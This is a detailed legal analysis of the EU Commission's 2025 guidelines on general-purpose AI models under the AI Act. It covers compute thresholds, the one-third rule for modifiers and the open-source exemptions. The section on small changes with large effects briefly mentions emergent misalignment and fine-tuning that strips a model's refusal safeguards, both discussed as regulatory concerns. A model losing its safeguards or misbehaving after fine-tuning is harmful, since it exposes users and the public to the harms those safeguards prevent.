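# The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models and their providers under the AI Act

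## Which AI models count as general-purpose?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, but Chapter V covers the models inside them. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark.

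The AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 53 requires all of them (with some relief for open-source releases) to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, broadly those whose capabilities match the most advanced models. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

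A developer cannot tell from this whether a particular model is general enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give numerical criteria for deciding. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office, and it says in section 1 that it will base enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

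The July 2025 text still appears to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026 but describes the same content. The publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025 and lists no revision. Formally, the Commission approved the content of a draft that day, and the page lists no separate act of adoption.

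### The 10^23 criterion

In section 2.1, the Commission sets an "indicative criterion". A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The language can be text, including computer code, or audio. The criterion is indicative because in exceptional cases a model can meet it but not count as general-purpose because it lacks generality, or miss it and still count because it has generality.

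The Commission considered listing the tasks a general-purpose model must perform, but found this unworkable because there are too many. It also wanted a criterion that small developers could easily check. Recital 98 of the Act offered a starting point. It treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on "a large amount of data", but it does not define "large". Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for parameters and data.

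In its April 2025 consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the AI Office judged benchmarks too immature to classify models reliably. A footnote in the final guidelines leaves open the possibility of using them.

The Commission chose language as a qualifying modality because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It holds that no other modality brings such a wide range of capabilities. It also includes image and video generators, though they are narrower, because a user can ask in words for almost any picture and because recital 99 mentions such content as a typical product of general-purpose models.

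The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, which the AI Office took to be the typical training compute of a one-billion-parameter model. Several of the reference models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits and were trained only for research. The Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover and removed them from the sample, which raised the typical figure and led to a threshold ten times higher. Many models still exceed it. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP when the guidelines appeared, and another 126 that might be.

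### Estimating training compute

Providers may use any method of estimation. The Commission describes two in section A.2 of the annex. The first works from the model's architecture. For large dense language models built on the transformer, the standard design, it is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments a model reads. The six reflects about two operations per parameter per token on the forward pass through the network and four on the backward pass that adjusts it. "Dense" matters here, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. In the draft, the AI Office noted that only the active parameters should count in such cases.

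Take the annex's Model A, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second and U the average share of that peak actually used. Model H, with one billion parameters, took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the annex gives 6.5 × 10^23).

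So the larger model falls below the line, and the one with about a quarter of its parameters lands well above it. The annex's full set of reference models has more of the same:

| Model | Parameters | Training input | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B, image | 1 billion | 200,000 A100 hours | 10^23 |
| C, language | 600 million | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
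| D, language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E, language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F, language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G, language | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H, language | 1 billion | 370,000 H100 hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

Model C meets the Commission's criterion with fewer parameters than recital 98 mentions. Model A does not meet it, although it has nearly four times the number in the recital and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which most people would consider a large amount of data. Anyone who read only the recital would call Model A general-purpose. Because the Commission's criterion suggests otherwise, the model's provider would have to consult the wording of Article 3(63) to be certain.

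Model H has one billion parameters, so 6PD matches its hardware-based total only if it was trained on about 110 trillion tokens, three times the largest figure in the table. Either the real utilisation was far below 50% or the hours covered more than ordinary training. Utilisation would have to drop below about 8% to bring Model H under the threshold, so even a fairly large error would not change its classification. But the two methods can evidently disagree by much more than the Commission's tolerance.

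To meet that tolerance, the estimate must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. For Model A, the upper end of the margin is 9.8 × 10^22, just short of the threshold. The margin for an estimate of 8 × 10^22 would cross the threshold, and the annex has no rule for that case. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so training at lower precision does not reduce the count.

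### What goes into the count

The two thresholds use different measures of compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, section A.1 counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To determine whether a model carries systemic risk, the provider must calculate cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

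The cumulative count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (text or other material that a model generates for use in training) if the data are not publicly accessible. This includes the compute used for samples the developer discarded. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100, because finding those ten required generating the full set. If a developer merges the weights of several models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights also counts.

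The exclusions are these:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that taught only the humans something;
- training the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs;
- training auxiliary models such as reward models, which score outputs during training;
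- recomputing intermediate values to save memory.

The exclusion for distillation covers the compute used to train the larger model, but not the compute used to generate private training text with it. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses it to generate private training text with 10^24 FLOP, and trains a small model on that text with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model's cumulative compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the sum of the last two amounts. Only the 2 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the small model counts toward the 10^23 FLOP test.

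The guidelines are less clear about how to classify a model distilled from another model by the same provider. Under section 2.2, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider develops from that run is still the same model, before or after release. (Other companies' modifications follow a separate rule, built around one third of the original compute.) The section mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A small model distilled from a provider's own flagship might therefore share the flagship's classification, however little compute went into it. It might instead be a new model if it had a large pre-training run of its own. The annex explains how to count the compute but doesn't settle whether the two are one model.

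### The 10^25 tier

Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model whose cumulative compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins, and notice can be due long before the model is finished. Providers submit the notice through EU SEND, a document platform described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method behind it.

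A provider can contest the classification in the same notice, mainly by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones (section 2.3.3). It should support this with actual or forecast benchmark results and, ideally, details of the model's architecture, data and training. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its duties continue while the Commission considers them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

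A provider may not argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of safeguards it has put in place or plans to. The Commission reasons that such a model still poses systemic risks, which someone must keep assessing and mitigating, and that the provider can count the safeguards towards its duties under Article 55. This seems right, because otherwise a company could avoid those duties by promising to do what they require, and nobody would be responsible for checking that it did.

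The Commission may also designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of other models in that category under the criteria in Annex XIII. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

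The Commission says that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, but the threshold that triggers the presumption is a fixed number. As the best models become more capable, the presumption covers more and more models that are no longer considered advanced, and each provider has to rebut it individually.

*Recital 111* of the Act already calls for adjusting the threshold over time to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Article 51(3) provides that the Commission "shall" amend it when necessary, although section 2.3.1 of the guidelines says only that the Commission is "empowered" to. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the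 experts who supported a revision. The Commission was to brief member states that September.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 made the compute-threshold review one of the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the official text of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated at 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement began.

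### Hard cases

Most of the Commission's examples are models that were trained with a lot of compute but can do only a narrow range of tasks. One transcribes speech and was trained with 10^24 FLOP. It meets the criterion because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does competently. Another plays chess and was also trained with 10^24 FLOP. It doesn't meet the criterion because it generates neither language nor images or video from text, and its narrow range supports the same conclusion. The chess model's developer can therefore rely on the criterion, whereas the transcription model's developer has to argue for an exception and should keep evidence to support it.

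The Commission does not always apply its criterion carefully in its examples. It says that a model for sharpening images meets the criterion because it "can generate images", but the criterion requires generating images from text, and a sharpening model starts from an image. The reasoning appears to be left over from the consultation draft, where any image output was enough. The model is too narrow to count as general-purpose either way.

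In the draft, the AI Office gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that could rebut the presumption, because it considered coding a narrow set of tasks. The final text drops this example and adds a footnote classing code as text. A code-only model above 10^23 FLOP now meets the criterion, and the Commission no longer suggests that such a model could rebut the presumption.

The most instructive case so far is ESM3, a family of models that design and analyse proteins, working across their amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the systemic-risk duties should apply to ESM3, but conclude that they currently do not. They read "language" in section 2.1 as human language, because the Commission's reasons for choosing it are about communicating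 and reasoning, and ESM3 neither takes in nor produces human language. They also think ESM3 closely resembles one of the Commission's examples of out-of-scope models, a model of "weather patterns or physical systems".

Their case for covering it anyway draws on the Act. Recital 98 refers to parameters and data, not language, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 110 lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk only if it is general-purpose, so a dangerous specialist model can fall outside both tiers. By their estimate, which they call subjective, ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps from forming the intention to releasing a biological weapon. Other researchers they cite doubt that today's biological tools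 add much to the real risk.

Qureshi and colleagues overstate the training compute of the smallest version, the one anybody can download. They give it as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and infer that it is ten times the threshold, but with the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they report, 6PD comes to about 6.5 × 10^21, a fifteenth of the threshold. Their figure is much closer to the 4.5 × 10^23 that the same formula gives for the 98-billion-parameter version. The open version, which worries them most, therefore probably fails both halves of the criterion, so a wider definition of "language" would not be enough to make it count as general-purpose.

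The remaining route is the exception for models that miss the criterion but are still general. Designing a new protein, predicting a structure and annotating a function are different tasks, but the Act does not specify whether tasks within one science can make up "a wide range". Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission either read Article 3(63) broadly and designate ESM3, or add a test for generality within a domain to section 2.1. The Commission could do either without new legislation, but the broad reading would fit poorly with its own weather example.

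ESM3 illustrates a wider complaint that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. The annex gives this complaint some support. Model A, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Model C, with 600 million, fall on opposite sides of the line, but nothing in the annex shows that Model C is more general. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that the 10^25 threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and adds that the compute figures are self-reported. None of the three jurisdictions Ansari surveys (the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom) has set up an independent technical means of checking them.

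The Commission accepts the first point. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable one at present, mainly because developers can calculate it, and it promises to keep looking for other measures that small companies could use. Its response on verification is weaker. Providers must document their estimates, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and evaluate models itself, but it would still be checking a company's account of its own training.

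The defence is strongest for most models, which are far from the threshold or plainly do many things. It weakens when someone invokes an exception, because the question is then whether the model displays "significant generality". The law-firm commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that this phrase still has no definition.

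## When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

The provider of a general-purpose model is usually easy to identify. In section 3.1, the European Commission describes common arrangements. If company A pays company B to build a model and then markets it, A is the provider. A is also the provider if it uploads its own model to a repository that company C hosts. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but might be the consortium itself, and the Commission will judge this case by case.

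Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Commission's examples include an API (an interface through which other software calls the model), a download, a copy on a customer's own servers and a chatbot on a website. They also include a model that only the company itself uses, if it uses the model for processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained a model solely to help it decide on loans would seem to have placed that model on the market.

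A developer that builds its own model into its own product and sells that product in the EU has also placed the model on the market. If it supplies the model to another company in the EU, which then builds and markets a product with it, the developer is the provider of the model and the other company may be the provider of the AI system.

Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a Brazilian firm, which launches an app that uses it in France. The model reaches the EU market when the app does, and the American developer is its provider. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the model's use in systems meant for the EU, the Brazilian firm becomes the provider.

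Section 3.1.3 does not reduce the duties of a company in the Brazilian firm's position, so on the face of it the firm must document the training of a model it did not train and summarise data it may never have seen. Someone who modifies a model has much lighter duties.

Lawyers disagree about whether rebranding a model makes a company its provider. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that it should if the company uses its own name, by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems. They would count a firm that names the model after itself, as in "PromptCompany-GPT", but not one that picks a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law-firm guide, treats a company with an own-brand chatbot and modest fine-tuning as the provider of the system, not the model. CMS's reading is closer to the Act's text, because a firm that only renames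 someone else's model does not meet Article 3(3)'s requirement that a provider has developed the model or had it developed.

### The one-third rule

Recital 97 says that companies may modify or fine-tune models into new models, but the Act does not say when the modifier becomes the provider. In section 3.2 of the guidelines, the Commission says that a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

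The rule applies to downstream modifiers, meaning anyone who modifies the model other than the original provider or someone acting on its behalf. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it may be unclear whether the customer or the developer is modifying it. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

The threshold is relative because the same training data cost more compute on a larger model. With a fixed line of, say, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a modifier would cross it after about 5.6 billion tokens on a dense model with a trillion parameters, but only after 5.6 trillion tokens on a model with one billion. A relative line treats the two alike. This follows from the approximation C ≈ 6PD. If the modifier updates all the parameters, the condition is

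6 × P × D(new) > 1/3 × 6 × P × D(original)

and P cancels, leaving D(new) > 1/3 × D(original). The modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is equivalent to training on 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, a substantial amount for a specialist application, uses 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of one percent of the original compute. It would have to do this 50,000 times to reach the threshold.

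A modifier who uses a method that needs less compute per token can train on more tokens before reaching the threshold. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which saves roughly a third of the operations per token. By the same arithmetic, a modifier using LoRA would reach the threshold with about half as many tokens as were used to train the original model.

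If a modifier can neither know nor estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fallback is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.8 trillion tokens, which is one-sixth of the threshold that would apply if the modifier knew the original compute.

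If the original model's training compute exceeded the relevant classification threshold, the fallback is lower than the ordinary threshold of a third of that compute. A modifier therefore has good reason to ask for the compute figure or estimate it from published parameter and token counts. The fallback can be higher than the ordinary threshold if the Commission has designated the original model as carrying systemic risk even though its training took less than 10^25 FLOP, because the fallback is then a third of 10^25 FLOP.

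In the final guidelines, the fallback figures apply only when the modifier cannot determine the original model's training compute. Some summaries present them as the main rule. Fixed figures were the main rule in the April 2025 draft, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains, although the lower figure was then a third of 10^22 FLOP.

### What the new provider owes

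For a model without systemic risk, the Commission follows recital 109 and limits the new provider's technical documentation to the modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary to the data used in the modification. A new provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

If the original model carries systemic risk, a modifier who becomes the provider takes on all the duties that apply to such models and must notify the Commission. The Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities because the original had them. It reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk, so the modifier must assess it.

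The guidelines do not expressly address modifications to a model just below the systemic-risk tier. Under the draft, a modifier became the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original training and the modification together used more than 10^25 FLOP. If the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a modification above the one-third threshold for becoming a provider, about 2.7 × 10^24, would have met that test. The Commission dropped the rule, and section 3.2.2 covers only originals already in the tier, so whether the modifier now provides a model with systemic risk has to be inferred from other provisions.

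A modifier who uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP becomes the provider, because the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. The cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption in Article 51(2) applies regardless of who did the training. The modifier would probably have to meet the full systemic-risk duties, even though the original provider never had to.

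A modifier who adds only 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP also takes the total past 10^25, but this is less than a third of the original model's training compute. The model would then be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, yet the indicative criterion would not make the modifier its provider, and the original provider had no part in the change. This gap exists for base models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, a modifier has to add more than a third to reach 10^25.

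Because its criterion is only indicative, the Commission could close the gap by treating a model's move into the systemic-risk tier as a significant change in systemic risk. Keeping the draft rule would have been simpler. Hacker and Holweg supported that rule because it stopped companies from avoiding the tier by splitting development between them.

### When the original provider keeps training

None of this applies to the original provider. Its later work on the same pre-training run counts as part of the same model, so it could use ten times the original compute on further training without creating a new one, whereas an outsider becomes a provider after using a third of the original compute. A new model requires a new large pre-training run, which a footnote to section 2.2 describes as the foundational run that builds the model's general capabilities.

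The draft guidelines were stricter, treating the original provider's own update as a distinct model if the update used more than a third of 10^22 FLOP. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 80 billion tokens, or half a percent of the original training, so a substantial update could easily have created a new model that needed its own documentation. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that the compute threshold for new models now applies only to downstream actors. The original provider must still keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue to assess the risks.

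The change matters most for older models. Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they placed them on the market before 2 August 2025, and in section 5.3 the Commission extends this to a model's whole lifecycle. If a company released a model in June 2025 and has updated it every few months since, even a version released in late 2026 appears to have until August 2027, provided every version descends from the same pre-training run. A competitor that started a new run and released the resulting model on the same day as that version would have to comply at once. Until August 2027, this rewards companies for extending old models.

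*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance professionals, says it is unclear how downstream modifiers of older models are to meet their duties while the original provider may still have until 2027 to comply. The best reading is probably that a modifier who becomes a provider after August 2025 has placed a new model on the market and gets no extra time. This is manageable for a model without systemic risk, because the modifier has to describe only its own work. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier would have to assess the whole model, perhaps without any documentation from the company that trained it.

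### Small changes with large effects

The main criticism of the one-third rule is that the compute used to modify a model does not determine how much its behaviour changes. Hacker and Holweg point to emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning makes a model misbehave in unexpected ways, and to modifications that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Both take far less than a third of the original compute. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that advances in fine-tuning and distillation may soon make compute a poor proxy for risk.

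Hacker and Holweg were responding to the draft, but the final text keeps the one-third fraction. They rejected the option of treating every fine-tune as substantial unless tests show that the risks are unchanged, because it would burden small companies too heavily. Their alternative keeps the compute threshold and adds a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong, adapted from engineering. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found major new risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not.

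They would apply the scan even where nobody has changed the weights. A company that connects a model to its ordinary archive would not become a provider, but one that connects it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might. It is hard to see how connecting a model to files modifies the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that everything else belongs to the system. On that definition, the second company has built a dangerous system around an unmodified model.

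Hacker and Holweg's test would make a real difference only for models with systemic risk, whose providers have to assess and mitigate the risks. One of their examples is a fine-tuned model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. If the original model is in the ordinary tier, provider status would oblige the modifier to write documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a data summary, but not to fix the problem. The case for the test is good for models with systemic risk, because a company could fine-tune one on extremist forums for very little money and, if only compute counted, owe no safety duties.

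The Commission has some room to deal with that company, since the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But section 3.2 gives no example of a modification that counts despite falling below the one-third compute threshold, so a company making a smaller modification cannot tell when it might become a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a modified model complies when the modifier stays below the threshold.

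The Commission gives three reasons for setting the threshold there. It expects a modification of that size to change the model enough to matter to authorities and to companies building on it. Such a modification will probably also use enough data to raise copyright questions. For models with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original provider cannot foresee the effect of such a modification, which implies that the provider can foresee the effect of smaller ones.

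That implication is doubtful. After the guidelines came out, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published an external study on modified models, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. In it, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) report that they know of no technique for bounding how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will arrive soon. Still, the developer of an open-weight model can foresee, without predicting every fine-tune, that somebody will remove its safeguards, and it can test for that before release.

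Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways of measuring change. The first is to test both models and compare either their capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. The second is faster and cheaper, and uses proxies such as the compute, the amount of data and the method of fine-tuning. They recommend experiments to test how well the proxies predict changes in behaviour, but set no threshold, which they consider a policy decision. The Commission cites no such experiments for its figure of one third, only an "expectation" that modifications of that size will cause a significant change.

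The one-third rule is simple to apply. A company needs only a calculator, and most companies need no further assessment. Endal and colleagues describe an IT firm that sells a platform of GPT-4 chatbots under a new name, with its own prompts and document search. The firm worried that it had become a model provider and concluded that it had not, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. A consequence scan would require thousands of such firms to carry out another assessment. A better compromise would be to keep the one-third rule for ordinary models and, for models with systemic risk, list some low-compute modifications that also make the modifier a provider, beginning with the deliberate removal of safeguards.

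### Reinforcement learning and Cursor's Composer

The Commission wrote in section 3.2 that few modifications would currently meet its criterion. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu knew of no public model that met even the lower thresholds in the draft. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to favour what worked, has changed this because it can use enormous amounts of compute. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training may have accounted for 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1, or two thirds as much as all earlier training. A developer who post-trained someone else's model in the same proportion would be well above the Commission's threshold.

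The narrower count for ordinary models covers the compute used for the updates themselves, but perhaps not the compute used to generate the attempts. Leaving out generation lowers the count by about a quarter if the developer trains once on every attempt, and by more if the developer discards many attempts. The cumulative count for the systemic-risk tier should include generation of the attempts, as it includes the generation of private synthetic data.

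For example, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from the coding tool Cursor describes a model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor first continued the pre-training, mostly on code, and then ran reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, updating all the parameters. According to VentureBeat, Cursor's Lee Robinson put the base model's share of the total compute at roughly a quarter. The next version, Composer 2.5, uses the same base, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's own share of the compute for that version as 85%.

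These shares are enough to apply the one-third rule, but estimating the totals also requires the base model's compute. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that the earlier Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, the formula 6PD gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the further training that produced K2.5 would add to that.

| Model | Cursor's share of compute | Cursor's compute relative to the base | Estimated total (FLOP) |
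|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 75% | 3 times | at least 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | 5.7 times | at least 2 × 10^25 |

Cursor's compute for Composer 2 is nine times the one-third threshold. Cursor doesn't explain what it counted in either share, but almost nine tenths of its compute would have to be ineligible to bring Composer 2 below the threshold. Cursor also looks like a downstream modifier rather than a contractor for Moonshot. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot described an authorised commercial partnership in which Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Hosting makes it less clear who controls the weights, but Cursor chose the training and sells the result as its own model.

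The totals matter more because, if they are roughly right, a modifier has taken a base model from below 10^25 FLOP to above it, which is the case the final guidelines leave out. On the reading above, Cursor would be presumed to provide a model with systemic risk if it offers Composer in the EU. Composer 2 is close enough to the threshold that an error in the estimate could change which side it falls on, but Composer 2.5 would stay above it even if its true total were 30% lower than estimated.

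Cursor could argue that Composer is not general-purpose because the company specialised it "entirely on coding ability". Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a modification can narrow a model so much that it might lose that status. But the Commission counts code as text, and Composer also answers questions and writes plans. Hacker and Holweg add that a model able to write software for hospitals, banks and weapons is hardly narrow. Cursor could instead argue that Composer is not among the most advanced models, though in its own report the company calls Composer 2 "a frontier-level coding model".

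Cursor is training its next model, a much larger one, from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, so the modifier question may not arise. The one-third rule will not apply to the model, and the partners will only need to settle which of them is the provider.

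## Which open-source models are exempt, and from what?

Cursor could build Composer on Kimi K2.5 because Moonshot AI had published the model's weights. The AI Act encourages such releases by relieving their providers of some duties, on conditions that the European Commission interprets in section 4 of the guidelines. An exempt provider does not have to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities (Article 53(1)(a));
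- give documentation to companies that build AI systems on the model (Article 53(1)(b));
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere (Article 54).

The provider of an exempt model must still follow a policy on EU copyright law, including by respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining, and publish a summary of the training content. In section 4.1, the Commission reasons that public weights and information about the model already provide transparency, so the Act can relax its transparency duties. But they reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

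These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, however open they are. The Commission does not explain why, but one good reason is that a provider cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

Other models qualify for the exemption only if the licence is free and open-source, the provider does not monetise the model, and the weights and certain information are public.

### What the licence must allow

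Under section 4.2.1, the licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider loses the exemption if any of these rights is missing. The provider may require credit and require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same or comparable terms. It may also verify users for safety reasons, but it may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

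The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- non-commercial or research-only use;
- a ban on redistributing the model or its components;
- limits based on the number of users, such as an extra licence above a certain monthly figure;
- separate commercial licences for specific uses.

A restriction that affects only a few very large companies still disqualifies the licence. The exemption applies to the provider, so it can't depend on the size of the user.

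The Commission is less consistent about safety restrictions. It first says that the licence should allow use "without any restrictions" except those on attribution and the terms of redistribution. Later in the same section, it allows licences to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be specific, proportionate and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

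The two passages are consistent only if the second is an exception to the first. A ban on using the model to develop biological weapons would then be acceptable. A ban on all military use is harder to justify, because it would also stop an army hospital from using the model to translate patient leaflets. A ban on competing with the provider would not be acceptable, because it protects the provider's business rather than the public. The Commission gives no examples of its own, so a developer with a long acceptable-use policy has to judge each restriction itself.

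Because of this exception, the Commission's idea of open source also differs from the open-source movement's. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not accept licences that restrict fields of use, even for good reasons. A developer could therefore add a safety clause to its licence and keep the exemption, even though the Initiative would not consider the model open source.

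### What counts as charging for it

Under Recital 103 of the Act, providers of exempt models cannot charge for access, use, modification or distribution. In section 4.2.2 of the guidelines, the Commission extends this to less direct ways of making money. Dual licensing, where academics use the model for free and companies pay, counts as monetisation. Requiring users to buy support also counts, as does hosting the model only on the provider's own platform if that platform charges users or carries paid advertising.

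A company that publishes its weights can still qualify for the exemption if it sells technical support, extra tools or API access, as long as nobody needs to buy these to use the model. Transactions between microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and very low turnover) don't rule out the exemption either.

The Commission also allows "premium versions of the model with advanced features", which fits poorly with its lifecycle rule in Section 2.2. If a company releases a basic model openly and sells a better, closed version developed from the same pre-training run, the rule treats them as one model, even though only some of that model's weights are public. Exempting only the open version would be sensible, but the guidelines do not specify this.

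Collecting personal data as a condition of access counts as monetisation unless the provider uses the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it. A developer that requires a name and email address before a download can therefore keep the exemption if it uses them only to screen for misuse, but not if it passes them to its sales team.

### What must be public

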